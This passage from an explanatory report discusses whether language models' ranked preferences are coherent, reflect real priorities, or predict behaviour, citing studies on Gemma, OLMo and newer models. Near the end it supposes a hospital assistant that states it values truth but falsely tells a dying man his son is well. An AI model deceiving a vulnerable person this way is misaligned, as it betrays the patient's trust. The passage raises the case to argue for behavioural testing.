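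When a component of a model's rankings matches one found in people's rankings, that suggests it reflects a real priority, because confusion would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. By that test, Gemma 3's components look more like confusion, while Gemma 4's protection of the vulnerable looks like a real priority, probably one it learned from people. But many people hold the opposite priority, so the match doesn't show that Gemma 4 is right.

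Consistency isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. OLMo 3 had a single component for half-lives, and the researchers suspect that some models did so because they lacked the information to produce conflicting answers and defaulted to one uninformative ranking. A model with a single moral ordering could likewise have a bad one. If a complete and transitive correct ordering exists, a model's inconsistent choices can't all be right. In a cycle of three, at least one choice must be wrong, but the cycle doesn't show which.

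### Stated priorities and behaviour

Even a stable choice ranking may not predict what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, which is far better than chance when there are many options. However, the models only stated a choice, with nothing at stake, so the test doesn't show how they would act.

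*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on forced choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and no model fell below 88.9 percent on any topic. The paper then used those rankings in behavioural experiments and reports that the preferences failed to act as incentives. Incoherent answers can't explain this failure, since the rankings fitted the choices so well.

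A model that ranks one country's people above another's may not act on that ranking, which makes the exchange rates less alarming. Good answers are also less reassuring, because a hospital assistant that always ranks truth above a comforting lie when asked might still falsely tell a dying man that his son is well. To test this, a developer would have to ask the assistant the man's question many times, in the setting where patients will use it, and count how often it lies.
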